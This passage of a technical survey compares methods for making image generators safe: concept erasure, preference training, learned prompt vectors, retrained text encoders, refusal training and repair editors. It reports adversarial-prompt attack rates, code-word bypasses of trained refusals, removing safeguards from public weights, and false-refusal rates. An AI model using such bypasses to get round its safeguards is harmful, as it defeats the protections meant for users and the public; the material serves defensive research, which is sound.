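AlignGuard also worked on prompts unlike its training data. On two sets of prompts written by people, it cut the share of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images that were unsafe from 36% to 11% (I2P) and from 52% to 16% (Unsafe Diffusion). On 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts absent from its training data, the share fell from 41% to 6%. Four methods of disguising harmful prompts as innocent-looking text succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time against the original generator and between 7% and 12% against AlignGuard. The images remained as varied as before.

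The next-best method was Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a concept-erasure method, which produced unsafe images for 22% of AlignGuard's own test prompts. The comparison was uneven because ESD received only the names of the seven categories, while AlignGuard trained on thousands of prompts and pictures. However, giving the erasure methods all 723 keywords ruined the generator's output. One of them, UCE, had an unsafe share of only 2%, but its FID was 245 and its CLIP score was 3, so its pictures had almost nothing to do with the prompts. A low unsafe share therefore means little without a measure of image quality.

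An outside test confirmed the gain in safety but found a larger loss in image quality. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with AlignGuard, which they called by its earlier name, SafetyDPO. On the I2P prompts, AlignGuard cut Stable Diffusion 1.4's share of unsafe images from 38.1% to 11.4%, almost exactly as Liu and colleagues had found for version 1.5. But FID rose by 6.2 points, from 14.7 to 20.9, compared with a rise of 1.2 in Liu and colleagues' test. For SDXL, FID rose by 9.3 points in Poppi and colleagues' test and 6.3 in Liu and colleagues'. The larger rises are probably more reliable, because Poppi and colleagues used 30,000 captions and Liu and colleagues used 3,000.

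### From the empty prompt to the safe counterpart

ESD trains a generator to do the opposite of what the unwanted prompt asks. A frozen copy of the generator makes two predictions for the same noisy picture z, one with the unwanted prompt and one with an empty prompt. With ε̂_ref for the frozen copy's predictions, the target is:

ε̂_ref(z, empty) − η · [ε̂_ref(z, harmful) − ε̂_ref(z, empty)]

The term in brackets is what the unwanted prompt adds to the prediction. ESD computes its target by subtracting this term, multiplied by a strength η, from the prediction for the empty prompt. Training then reduces the squared difference between the target and the fine-tuned generator's prediction for the unwanted prompt.

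PAIR, the method of Kim and colleagues, keeps this form but replaces the empty prompt with the safe counterpart:

ε̂_ref(z, safe) − η · [ε̂_ref(z, harmful) − ε̂_ref(z, safe)]

To see what the replacement does, imagine that a prediction consists of only two numbers, one for "there is a person" and one for "the person is nude". With η = 1, the targets are:

| | Empty prompt | Nude person | Clothed person | ESD's target | PAIR's target |
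|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Nudity | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

ESD pushes away from both the person and the nudity, because the unwanted prompt adds both. In PAIR's target, the person cancels out of the bracket, so PAIR subtracts only the nudity. Real predictions contain thousands of numbers that don't separate so neatly, but the example shows how ESD can damage "person" while erasing "nudity".

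Kim and colleagues condition the frozen copy on the pictures as well as the captions, using an existing module called IP-Adapter that lets a generator take a picture as part of its prompt. The "safe" prediction therefore reflects the actual clothed figure, and the "harmful" one reflects the actual nude. The generator being trained receives only the harmful caption and a noisy version of the harmful picture. It never has to reproduce the safe picture, which may be one reason swapping one instruction-based editor for another had so little effect on PAIR.

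ESD obtains the noisy picture z by running the generator partway, whereas PAIR adds noise to an existing harmful picture. PAIR's approach is faster and worked better, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.67% instead of 6.33%.

Training has two phases. In the first, the frozen copy receives both pictures and captions, which gives precise targets. In the second, it receives only captions, because users will supply only text. Either phase alone gave an ASR of 4.00% or more. Mixing the two at random worked about as well as running them in order, so the generator needs both kinds of target but not in a particular order.

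### PAIR's starting weights

Kim and colleagues use the pairs to choose a starting point for training, whereas ordinary LoRA starts from a neutral state and relies on training to determine which changes help. They build on DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats each column of a weight matrix as a vector and trains its length and direction separately. In their experiments, large changes in direction were associated with more damage to the picture's layout, so they wanted to change direction only where it would help.

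Before training, the researchers measure how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the network's weights, first on the harmful pictures and then on the safe ones. They initialize the adapter to align with the parts of the network that matter a lot for the harmful pictures but little for the safe ones. They also adjust the frozen weights to cancel the adapter's initial effect, so the generator behaves as before until training begins.

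The adapter covers only the cross-attention layers, through which the text influences the picture, and contains 0.05% of the model's parameters. Applying it to every layer cut the ASR to 0.67% but lowered SSIM from 0.751 to 0.707. A higher rank weakened PAIR's erasure, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found for AlignGuard. The best rank may therefore depend on the loss.

### PAIR's results

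The main test removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ASR comes from prompts in I2P, the next three columns give the success rates of three kinds of adversarial prompt, and SSIM again measures closeness to the original generator's pictures:

| Method | ASR | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.00% | 88.00% | 70.53% | 100.00% | 17.56 | 26.48 | – |
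| SPM | 25.00% | 70.50% | 41.05% | 40.00% | 18.15 | 26.35 | 0.807 |
| ESD | 8.00% | 30.10% | 12.63% | 67.37% | 18.65 | 25.32 | 0.746 |
| RECE | 6.33% | 40.60% | 3.16% | 8.42% | 17.52 | 26.00 | 0.720 |
| PAIR | 2.67% | 7.50% | 7.37% | 20.00% | 16.93 | 25.10 | 0.751 |

Among the six erasure methods that Kim and colleagues compared, PAIR removed the most nudity under ordinary prompts and had the best FID, but it had the lowest CLIP score. RECE, which edits the weights with a formula instead of training them, resisted two of the three attacks better than PAIR and followed harmless captions more closely. SPM, another adapter method, preserved the most structure, mainly because it changed so little.

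Fifty volunteers compared pictures from PAIR, ESD, RECE and a fourth method, and chose PAIR's 49.2% of the time. They judged first whether the nudity was gone and then whether the rest of the scene remained.

Kim and colleagues also separated the effect of the paired loss from the effect of the starting weights:

| Trained weights | Loss | ASR | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | ESD | 8.00% | 18.65 | 0.746 |
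| All weights | PAIR | 6.67% | 18.63 | 0.751 |
| Ordinary LoRA | ESD | 12.00% | 20.89 | 0.748 |
| Ordinary LoRA | PAIR | 4.33% | 19.06 | 0.735 |
| PAIR's adapter | ESD | 6.33% | 18.63 | 0.750 |
| PAIR's adapter | PAIR | 2.67% | 16.93 | 0.751 |

The paired loss removed more nudity in all three cases but hardly affected how much of the original layout survived. SSIM rose by 0.005 or less in two cases and fell by 0.013 with ordinary LoRA. Kim and colleagues present better preservation as the main advantage of pairs, but their nudity results mostly show better removal with similar preservation.

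The evidence that PAIR preserves the original image is stronger for artistic style. When Kim and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, PAIR and ESD both had an ASR of 1% or less, but PAIR's images were closer to the originals, with a DINO similarity of 0.836 against ESD's 0.743. RECE came close to PAIR on this measure too, at 0.829.

The appendix to their paper tests nudity removal on three newer generators:

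| Generator | ASR before | ASR with ESD | ASR with PAIR | SSIM with ESD | SSIM with PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 38.33% | 9.00% | 5.33% | 0.760 | 0.820 |
| SDXL | 30.00% | 18.00% | 12.00% | 0.891 | 0.853 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 37.00% | 9.33% | 5.67% | 0.770 | 0.793 |

PAIR removed more nudity than ESD in every comparison. On SDXL, it preserved less of the layout and still produced unsafe images for 12% of the test prompts. The result on FLUX.1-dev matters most for current systems, because that generator uses flow matching and a transformer instead of Stable Diffusion's older design.

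PAIR handles far fewer kinds of harm than AlignGuard. Kim and colleagues trained one model to remove both nudity and Van Gogh's style, which raised the ASR for nudity from 2.67% to 3.67% and for style from 1.00% to 2.50%. They did not try dozens of concepts at once. Some of AlignGuard's categories would also be hard to express in PAIR, such as "harassment", which has no single look that a short prompt could capture.

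### A learned addition to the prompt

PromptGuard's trained vector stands for an invented word, which Yuan and colleagues add to the text encoder's vocabulary. Training adjusts only that word's vector, and the software then attaches the word to the end of every prompt. For harmful training prompts, the loss combines the error on the safe picture with the error on the harmful one:

(1 − λ) · E(safe picture) − λ · E(harmful picture)

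The published formula omits the squaring, but its description is consistent with a squared error. For harmless prompts, the loss is the ordinary error. The number λ sets the balance between approaching the safe picture and avoiding the harmful one.

Unlike DPO, this loss has no reference model and no sigmoid to shrink the gradient once the generator has learned a pair. It can keep falling as the error on the harmful picture grows, whether or not the safe picture improves. A single vector can do only limited damage, but for sexual content, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions from 26.33 to 23.84 while cutting the unsafe share from 12.0% to 3.5%. At λ = 0.5, however, the unsafe share was 30.5%, so some of the differences between settings may be due to chance.

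Yuan and colleagues trained one vector each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content and attached all four to every prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average share of unsafe images fell from 39.21% to 5.84%. Sexual content fell the most, from 71.17% to 1.50%, while political content had the highest share after training, at 12.17%. A second classifier gave almost the same average. The CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 26.52 to 25.96, and generation time rose from 1.38 to 1.39 seconds per image.

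Adding a category requires only one more vector, as Yuan and colleagues showed with self-harm. As with AlignGuard's experts, protection against one kind of harm carried over to others. The four existing vectors had already cut the unsafe share for self-harm prompts from 44.50% to 14.50%, while the new vector alone cut it to 23.50%. All five together cut it to 10.33%.

Yuan and colleagues used classifiers for all these judgements because they did not want to expose many people to the pictures. They also computed CLIP scores only for harmless captions, so the scores don't measure how much of the innocent content in a harmful request appears in the picture. PromptGuard did badly on this in Zhang and colleagues' test.

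### Retraining the text encoder

The text encoder can also learn from pairs. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that places captions and pictures in a shared space where a caption lies close to the pictures it describes. If the encoder learns to give "two men fighting outside a bakery" nearly the same vector as "two men talking outside a bakery", an unchanged image network will draw the men talking.

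Safe-CLIP, published in 2024, established this approach and is the encoder that Friedrich and colleagues combined with filtered training data. Each training example contained a real photograph, its caption, a harmful rewrite of the caption, and a picture generated from the rewrite. Training moved the embeddings of the harmful caption and picture towards those of their safe counterparts, and kept the embeddings of the real photograph and caption in place.

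*Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, which presents a rival method, found that Safe-CLIP also moved harmless concepts. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) had a language model list ten harmless phrases close to each kind of harm, such as "gut-wrenching laughter", and measured how far each had moved towards the empty prompt. The harmful concepts had moved by 16.6 on their scale on average, and the harmless phrases by 17.5. Many of the phrases were figures of speech, which photo captions rarely contain, so the average may exaggerate the effect on everyday prompts. But training on pairs did not protect every ordinary prompt. When they asked for a chef slicing a piece of meat, both the knife and the meat disappeared.

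Wrong labels may have been part of the problem. Safe-CLIP was trained as if every generated caption and picture were harmful. For ShieldCLIP, Poppi and colleagues, from the same group, built a new set of 195,000 quadruplets and had classifiers label each generated caption and picture separately. Only 52.3% of the generated pairs were harmful in both parts. In 30.5%, a harmful caption had produced a harmless picture; in 8.4%, only the picture was harmful; and in 8.8%, neither was. People who checked 1,000 pairs agreed with 86% of the caption labels and 81% of the picture labels, so the new labels are better but still contain many errors.

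ShieldCLIP uses a different loss for each case. Let T be the encoder in training and T₀ a frozen copy of the original. For a harmful caption, the main term is:

−cos(T(harmful caption), T₀(safe caption))

This term is lowest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The loss has an equivalent term for harmful pictures. For harmless captions and pictures, real or generated, the loss keeps the vector close to its original position. If only the caption or only the picture is harmful, an extra term moves the harmful one towards its harmless partner and leaves the partner where it is. If both are harmful, another term keeps them matched to each other while they move.

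These extra terms compare each caption with many pictures at once, so that the caption ends up closer to its own picture than to the rest. Without any such comparisons, the vectors lost their structure and FID rose to 80.3.

On the I2P prompts, ShieldCLIP cut the share of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 38.1% to 3.5%. DES, a rival encoder method, left 3.9%, AlignGuard 11.4% and Safe-CLIP 21.8%. For SDXL, ShieldCLIP cut the share from 33.6% to 4.6%, while Safe-CLIP left 8.2% and AlignGuard 8.7%. ShieldCLIP also ranked first under LlavaGuard, a classifier not used to label the training data. Twenty people compared images side by side and preferred ShieldCLIP's to those of Safe-CLIP and AlignGuard, both for safety and for keeping the content of the prompt.

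To find out how much the new data contributed, Poppi and colleagues trained both methods on both datasets and measured the unsafe share on I2P:

| Method | Old quadruplets | New quadruplets |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8% | 8.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | 7.4% | 3.5% |

Better data and a better loss each removed more than half of the remaining unsafe pictures. The separate labels accounted for part of this. When Poppi and colleagues went back to labelling every generated item as harmful, ShieldCLIP's share of unsafe pictures rose from 3.5% to 6.7%. Correct labels matter for harmless requests, but here they also made the generator safer, perhaps because contradictory examples had weakened the training.

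The safety training still reduced image quality, raising FID from 14.7 to 17.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 15.7 for Safe-CLIP. One setting that gave more weight to preservation kept FID at 15.1 but raised the unsafe share on Poppi and colleagues' own test prompts from 1.0% to 3.3%. The retrained encoder's accuracy on a standard test of naming dishes also fell, from 88.1% to 79.5%, though Safe-CLIP's had fallen further, to 74.8%. This fits the case of the chef, but nobody has repeated Vice and colleagues' test on ShieldCLIP.

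### What each method changes and costs

None of the four methods noticeably slows down the finished generator. They differ more in what they train and in how easily someone with a copy of the model could reverse the result:

| Method | What training changes | Reported training cost | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignGuard | A LoRA, which the developer can merge into the weights | About 2 hours per category for Stable Diffusion and 18 for SDXL, on one graphics processor | Further training, if merged |
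| PAIR | An adapter on the cross-attention layers | 24 minutes per concept on one graphics processor, plus 83 to make the pairs | Further training, if merged |
| PromptGuard | One vector per category | 1,000 to 3,000 training steps per vector | Leave out the vectors |
| ShieldCLIP | The text encoder | Up to 50 passes through the data, on 8 or 16 graphics processors | Load the original encoder |

AlignGuard needs about 14 hours of training on Stable Diffusion and 126 on SDXL to cover seven categories. ShieldCLIP requires the most training, but the result works in any system that uses the same encoder. A generator with a different text encoder would need its own retrained version. Poppi and colleagues also put ShieldCLIP's image encoder into LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, and this cut the share of harmful descriptions on one set of unsafe photographs from 58.6% to 12.5%.

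A company that runs the generator on its own servers can use any of the four methods, because users can't remove the added parts. PromptGuard is the easiest to try and to withdraw if it blocks too much. Once the weights are public, PromptGuard and ShieldCLIP offer little protection against a determined user, who can reverse either one without training the model. Liu and colleagues recommend merging the LoRA into the weights and releasing only the merged model. That works only if the original weights have never been public, but those of every generator in these experiments have been.

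## Training a model to decline and draw nothing

A unified multimodal model can answer in words, so its training example for a harmful request can pair the request with a text reply and no image. The best evidence on this kind of training comes from VisTA (Visual Transformation and Abstention), a method Shi and colleagues described in October 2026. VisTA trains an image editor on pairs of closely related requests, one to carry out and one to decline.

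The requests VisTA declines are impossible but harmless, such as recoating the rear spoiler of a car that has none. VisTA therefore shows that an editor can learn to decline selectively, and how much editing ability it loses as a result. It doesn't show that the editor would decline a request to undress someone.

### What models do without this training

Shi and colleagues tested eight unified models on Draw-or-Decline, their benchmark of 1,050 pairs of possible and impossible edits. The best editor, UniREdit-BAGEL, completed 68.4% of the possible edits but refused only 0.4% of the impossible ones. No model refused more than 1.7% of them, even though any written refusal counted, including one followed by a picture.

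The models' written reasoning suggests that they rarely detected the problem. In half of its responses to impossible requests, UniREdit-BAGEL, which builds on the open model BAGEL, described something that was not in the picture, such as the missing object. BAGEL itself did not check the picture in 57.5% of its responses.

Open unified models also rarely decline harmful requests. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked several of them for harmful pictures and recorded no refusals from Emu3, Janus-Pro or JanusFlow. They argue that refusal is difficult for these models because they generate pictures in a separate process.

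BAGEL has lost much of its ability to refuse in text as well. Qwen2.5-7B, the language model it is built on, responded safely to 98.1% of harmful text requests, compared with 51.4% for BAGEL. Peng and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to begin its response with a word typical of a refusal. The combined probability of such words was 94% for Qwen2.5-7B and less than 0.002% for BAGEL.

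Lee and colleagues found that the commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 never declined in words to make a harmful picture. Every refusal came from the system around the model, which blocked the request.

### How Shi and colleagues made the pairs

VisTA's training set has 38,224 pairs, of which 33,024 show everyday scenes and 5,200 show mazes. Each scene pair uses one picture with two editing instructions, one possible and one impossible. An existing editing dataset supplied the picture, the possible instruction, written reasoning and the finished edit. Two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi-K3, each proposed an impossible instruction for the picture.

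An instruction counted as impossible if following it would break the rule that the rest of the picture must stay the same. For example, to recoat a spoiler that wasn't in the picture, the editor would first have to add one. An instruction didn't count as impossible just because it named a colour missing from the picture, since an editor can change colours. But an instruction to edit "the red tablet" was impossible if "red" identified which tablet to edit and none of the tablets was red.

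Each impossible instruction had to stay close to the original and contain no hint that the image model should refuse. The model that wrote the instruction also had to describe another picture on which it would work, so that the wording alone would not show whether to refuse. Developers could use the same rule for harmful requests. For example, "Close his raised hand into a fist" meets the rule because it is harmless in a picture of a man cheering alone.

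Shi and colleagues had Gemini and Kimi-K3 judge every proposed instruction without seeing its intended label, and kept only the instructions that both models judged impossible. Kimi-K3 then wrote an explanation of why each edit was impossible. Both models checked the explanation, and Kimi-K3 corrected any errors they found.

As in the benchmark, the two mazes in each pair have the same instruction and differ by one blocked cell. A program drew the mazes, and a search algorithm confirmed that only one in each pair had a solution.

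Three people audited 300 random pairs and found 2 in which the supposedly impossible request was unusable. Shi and colleagues left both in the training set. At that rate, about 250 pairs in total would be unusable, though with a sample this small the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 900. The audit did not cover the written explanations or the finished edits.

This error rate is much lower than the 23% that remained after the automatic check in SafetyPairs. One likely reason is that the impossible request needs no target picture. The developer writes only an instruction and an explanation, which avoids the step where image editors most often fail.

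### The loss

Every training response begins with reasoning. For a possible request, the reasoning plans the edit and the finished picture follows. For an impossible one, it explains which requirement the model cannot meet and ends with a short plain-text marker, after which the response stops. The loss for a batch of examples is:

L = (1 / N_text) · Σ ℓ_text(rᵢ | xᵢ, uᵢ) + λ · (1 / N_image) · Σ Fᵢ · ℓ_image(yᵢ | xᵢ, uᵢ, rᵢ)

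In example i, xᵢ is the source picture, uᵢ the instruction, rᵢ the written response and yᵢ the finished picture. The text loss ℓ_text falls as the model gives a higher probability to each correct piece of text, including the marker and the end of the response. The image loss ℓ_image is the squared error of flow matching. N_text and N_image are the numbers of text and image pieces the model learns to produce in the batch, and λ is 1.

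Fᵢ is 1 for a possible request and 0 for an impossible one, so only possible requests train the model to draw. Each batch of four pairs provides eight written responses and four pictures. The second term averages over only the pictures present, so the impossible requests do not dilute it.

Unlike DPO or PAIR, this loss doesn't push the model away from an unwanted picture, so the developer doesn't have to make one. But it leaves the model able to draw such a picture.

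Shi and colleagues fine-tuned all of UniREdit-BAGEL's weights except those in the two components that convert pictures into numbers. Training took 7.3 hours on eight graphics processors. Half of the training requests ended with a reminder to say so if no solution existed.

### Results

The table compares VisTA with prompting, with a separate vision-language model and with two other versions of the training. The reminder is the same sentence as in training, and the rows that don't mention it are results without it:

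| System | Possible edits completed | Impossible edits refused | Possible edits refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniREdit-BAGEL, the starting model | 68.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| UniREdit-BAGEL with a reminder | 68.3% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| BAGEL with a reminder | 34.7% | 55.0% | 28.9% |
| Separate vision-language model with a reminder | 48.9% | 83.6% | 27.8% |
| Training on possible edits only | 72.0% | 0.3% | – |
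| Training with generic refusals | 66.3% | 80.1% | 1.5% |
| VisTA | 74.3% | 93.0% | 0.8% |

After VisTA training, the model refused nearly all impossible requests and hardly any possible ones. It never produced a picture after refusing, and its refusal rate was at least 88% in every category. The reminder made almost no difference to the trained model.

The rise in editing success from 68.4% to 74.3% comes mostly from the mazes. The model solved 88.0% of the solvable mazes, up from 51.3%, while its average across the six categories of scenes rose only from 71.2% to 72.0%. A control model trained only on the possible edits reached 72.0% editing success overall but still refused almost nothing. It saw twice as many possible edits during training as VisTA did. Shi and colleagues trained each model only once, and they conclude only that learning to refuse did not harm editing.

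Prompting worked much less well. With the reminder, models either still refused very few requests or also refused many that they could have completed. One model, BAGEL-Canvas, refused 21.3% of the possible edits and only 16.0% of the impossible ones.

In the tests with a separate vision-language model, the model read the picture and the request, then rewrote the instruction for the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. Without the reminder, the largest of the four vision-language models recognised 38.6% of the impossible requests but could not stop the editor from drawing. With the reminder, it could stop the editor, but it also stopped it for more than a quarter of the possible edits. Shi and colleagues did not train any of the four for this task, so a trained model might do better.

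Even a low rate of false refusals can matter when few requests deserve refusal. If 1% of 100,000 requests deserved refusal and VisTA's rates held, the model would correctly refuse 930 requests and wrongly refuse 792, so nearly half of its refusals would be mistakes.

### Why the reasons matter

To test whether the reasoning helped, Shi and colleagues replaced it in every impossible example with one of 1,000 generic refusals that mentioned neither the picture nor the instruction. The pairs, the marker and the other training settings stayed the same. Refusals of impossible requests fell from 93.0% to 80.1%, and editing success fell from 74.3% to 66.3%, slightly below the starting model's rate.

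The difference was greatest for the mazes, where the model has to trace the path to determine whether a solution exists. It declined 41.3% of the impossible mazes when trained on generic refusals and 96.0% when trained on refusals that gave reasons. For scenes, the rates were 86.6% and 92.4%.

The explanations also gave the model thousands of extra descriptions of the pictures, so some of the benefit, especially for editing, may come from practice at interpreting images. Either way, a model probably learns less from refusal examples that all say "I cannot help with that" than from examples that explain the refusal.

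Refusal also carried over to kinds of request missing from the training set. A model trained without mazes refused 94.0% of the impossible ones. It must have relied on the picture, because every maze came with the same instruction. If it had refused mazes blindly, it could have solved only about 6% of the solvable ones, but it solved 48.0%. Each of its training pairs used one picture with two different instructions, so such pairs can teach a model to look at the picture, at least when the wording doesn't reveal the answer.

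### From impossible to harmful requests

The same response format and loss would work for harmful requests, with Fᵢ set to 0 whenever the policy forbids the edit. Giving reasons would probably help here too, since whether an edit is harmful can also depend on details of the picture.

Labels for harm would be harder to get right than labels for whether a maze has a path or how many ponds a picture contains, because harm depends on a policy that people interpret differently. Two vision-language models that agree a spoiler is missing may still make the same mistakes about hate or harassment, and even the best model in the SafetyPairs tests misjudged about a quarter of the pictures.

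The 94.0% refusal rate on unseen mazes may not carry over to an unseen category of harm. In all the impossible requests, the instruction conflicts with the picture, so a model can learn one test for all of them. Requests for nudity, forged receipts and hateful propaganda have much less in common.

Lee and colleagues found that, in some cases, a unified model could identify a request as harmful but still produced the picture. VisTA addresses this kind of gap by training the model to stop once its reasoning identifies a problem.

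Users also have little reason to disguise an impossible request, because no wording will make the edit possible. But someone who wants a harmful picture can keep rephrasing the request until the model complies. Shi and colleagues did not test VisTA against such attempts.

### When a refusal depends on the words

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) show how easily a refusal can attach to particular words. The title refers to models that can draw something accurately but cannot describe it. When they asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce famous film posters, its pictures got about 6% of the details wrong, while its written descriptions got 45% wrong.

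The researchers ran a safety test on text-to-image generation in Janus-Pro, a unified model with 7 billion parameters, using feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They first trained the model on 50 photographs of feet so that it would draw feet when a prompt asked for "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten Google results. The phrase imitated the code words that some online forums use for harmful material.

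They then trained the model to refuse. The training set had 110 prompts that asked for feet, some deliberately misspelled, each followed by the same one-sentence refusal. Another 110 prompts, picked at random from an ordinary dataset, were each followed by an agreement and a marker that starts a picture. None of the refusal prompts used the rare phrase, because the imagined developer didn't know about it.

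Across three training runs, the model refused 89% of prompts that mentioned feet and none of the safe prompts. The average refusal rate for the rare phrase was only 24%, and all of those refusals came from one run.

After this training, the model could still draw recognisable feet when Aerni and colleagues inserted the marker that starts a picture, which bypassed its choice between drawing and declining. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can insert the marker too, so this training, like a filter, mainly protects models that run on a company's own servers. Concept erasure suits openly released weights better.

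The experiment differs from VisTA in too many ways to show which difference mattered. It used 220 prompts, while VisTA used 76,448 examples. Its refusals included no reasons, and its safe prompts were not matched to the unsafe ones. Aerni and colleagues also planted the association with the rare phrase themselves.

### How to word the pairs

In the feet experiment, a model could get every training example right by checking for words related to feet. Matching the pairs more closely would not remove this shortcut if the forbidden word still appeared in every unsafe prompt and in no safe one.

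If a developer trains a model to decline pictures of fights, and every declined prompt contains "fighting" or "punching", the model may still draw "two men settling it the old way outside a bakery". The harmful prompts need to include slang, euphemisms, other languages and descriptions that never name the act. The harmless prompts need to use the suspicious words in innocent settings, as with knives in kitchens. One example is "two men sharing a bowl of punch outside a bakery". Random safe prompts like those in the feet experiment would not show whether a model had learned to refuse the word itself.

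Developers can't list every code word, but they can find more by generating pictures from a large and varied collection of prompts, using a classifier to pick out the harmful pictures, and adding the prompts that produced them to the training set. This method identifies prompts by the pictures they produce instead of the words they contain, but it misses any phrase that isn't in the collection.

Reasoning before drawing may not solve the problem. In another experiment, Aerni and colleagues trained models to draw portraits of 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the faces accurately but did little better than guessing when asked about features such as eye colour. A model with the same weakness could write an innocent plan for a coded request and then draw the harmful picture.

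Image editors have an advantage here because the source picture can show something the instruction hides, such as that the person in the photograph is a schoolchild. But the picture may not help if the instruction uses a code word for what to add.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained an image editor on matched harmful and harmless requests and reported both its refusals and its editing quality. The closest is SafeEditor, which Zhang et al. trained to repair unsafe pictures, not to decline requests. Lee et al. and Peng et al. tested existing models on harmful edits but did not train any to refuse them. Yang et al. measured how often deployed editors refuse, but not how well they edit.

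VisTA provides most of the design for such a study. The training set would need some pairs that share a picture, others that share an instruction, and a specific reason for each refusal. The study would also need a control model trained only on the harmless edits. The test would need harmful requests with wording that isn't in the training data, and harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones.

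## Training an editor to repair unsafe images

A developer can also leave the generator unchanged and train a second model to correct its pictures. Zhang and colleagues introduced one such model, SafeEditor, in October 2025. It takes a prompt and the picture a text-to-image generator made from it, writes what is unsafe about the picture and how to change it, and produces an edited version. It then checks the edit and repeats the process until it classifies the picture as safe. Given the watercolour of two men fighting outside a bakery, it might write that the picture shows violence, propose that the men talk instead, and edit the picture to show this.

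The pictures in the experiments all come from text-to-image generators. Nobody has tested SafeEditor on photographs that users upload.

### Making MR-SafeEdit

The training set, MR-SafeEdit, began with 27,253 prompts from existing collections. Of these, 21,753 were unsafe prompts in six categories: sexual content, violence, harassment, hate, illegal activity and shocking content. The other 5,500 were safe. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a picture for every prompt, and the pictures from unsafe prompts then went through a loop:

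1. GPT-4o receives the prompt, the picture and the content policy for that category of harm. It describes the picture, compares it with the policy, and decides whether to accept or refine it.
2. If the decision is to refine, GPT-4o describes the smallest change that would fix the picture and writes a new prompt.
3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws a new picture from the new prompt, and the loop starts again.

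The loop ran for one round in 12,595 cases, two in 6,617, three in 753 and four in 1,788. The published examples count the final acceptance as a round, so GPT-4o apparently accepted the first picture for 58% of the unsafe prompts. The increase from three rounds to four suggests that the loop stopped after the fourth round even if the picture was still unacceptable.

One prompt described a person with a "dead loser" sign. GPT-4o rewrote the prompt to specify a positive message, but the sign in the next image was gibberish. GPT-4o classified that image as harmless but rejected it because it did not match the new prompt. The third image had a sign with a message about love and kindness, and GPT-4o accepted it. In another case, the new prompt specified an aeroplane with "no explosion or damage visible", but the generator drew an explosion. Deleting those words from the prompt solved the problem.

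Each "edited" picture in the dataset is therefore a new picture, not an edit of the original. Zhang and colleagues argue that image editors need concrete instructions, and that unsafe elements are often too implicit to describe concretely. Helbling and colleagues did get concrete instructions from GPT-4o for SafetyPairs, but only about 22% of the resulting edits were usable. Generating a new picture avoids most of that waste, but the pairs match only loosely, which may teach an editor to redraw details it should keep.

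Finally, Zhang and colleagues split each sequence into single-round examples. The first example in a sequence contains the prompt and the original picture, and later ones contain only the latest picture. The target is GPT-4o's written reasoning, followed by the next picture if GPT-4o decided to refine the current one rather than accept it. Going by the published counts, the unsafe prompts produce about 35,000 examples and the safe ones 5,500.

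### Pictures to leave alone

SafeEditor ends the process by writing text without drawing a new picture. Accepted pictures in the training data teach it to do this. If every example ended in an edit, the model could learn to edit everything it received, so it would alter harmless pictures and never stop. Many of the accepted pictures come from the unsafe prompts, but those all concern suspicious subjects. The safe prompts add ordinary subjects, such as people standing in a street beside a bicycle.

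GPT-4o accepted 5,465 of the 5,500 pictures from safe prompts. This is weak evidence of the pictures' quality, because "accept" was the only sample answer in the instructions. No experiment left out the safe prompts, so their contribution is also unknown.

A related method shows that a model can easily learn to change too much. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to look at a picture and either keep it or rewrite the prompt for the original generator to try again. The same loop produced MR-SafeEdit, but here it runs while the user waits. Their classifiers flagged about half of the original pictures from the test prompts, yet the 3-billion-parameter version kept only 8% of all the originals, so it must have replaced many harmless ones. A 7-billion-parameter version kept 37%.

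Both versions received a bonus during training for keeping a picture, but the data probably counteracted this bonus. All the prompts came from a set of toxic prompts, and GPT-4.1, which chose the right response for each, had instructions to keep a picture only if the prompt and the picture were both "absolutely safe".

### Nexus-Gen and the training

SafeEditor started from Nexus-Gen, an open unified multimodal model that a different team built from two existing models (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *Nexus-Gen*). Its language model, which comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reads text and pictures and produces either words or vectors that describe a picture. A decoder adapted from the generator FLUX.1-dev then turns the vectors into a picture. Because the decoder works from those vectors, it redraws the whole picture, including the parts that should stay the same.

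The language model's loss has three terms:

L = 0.1 · L_text + 0.5 · L_squared + 0.5 · L_cosine

L_text is the same kind of text loss that VisTA uses. The other two terms compare the predicted picture vectors with the correct ones. L_squared measures the squared difference and helps with fine detail, while L_cosine compares the vectors' directions and helps with meaning. An example that ends in acceptance has no output picture, so only the text term applies.

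Zhang and colleagues reused Nexus-Gen's losses for editing and for understanding pictures. They trained all the weights of the language model and froze both the decoder and the component that reads pictures. SafeEditor therefore learned what to change and when to stop, but its ability to render pictures is the same as Nexus-Gen's. Training took three passes through the data on eight H100 GPUs.

### Comparison with filters

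The first test measured false alarms on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 that GPT-4o had judged safe. The prompts came from I2P, from SneakyPrompt (a set of about 200 sexual prompts) and from OVERT. These are the shares of safe pictures that each system got wrong:

| System | What it checks | I2P | SneakyPrompt | OVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentGuard | Prompt | 29.32% | 24.69% | 16.75% |
| GuardT2I | Prompt | 0.78% | 1.23% | 0.83% |
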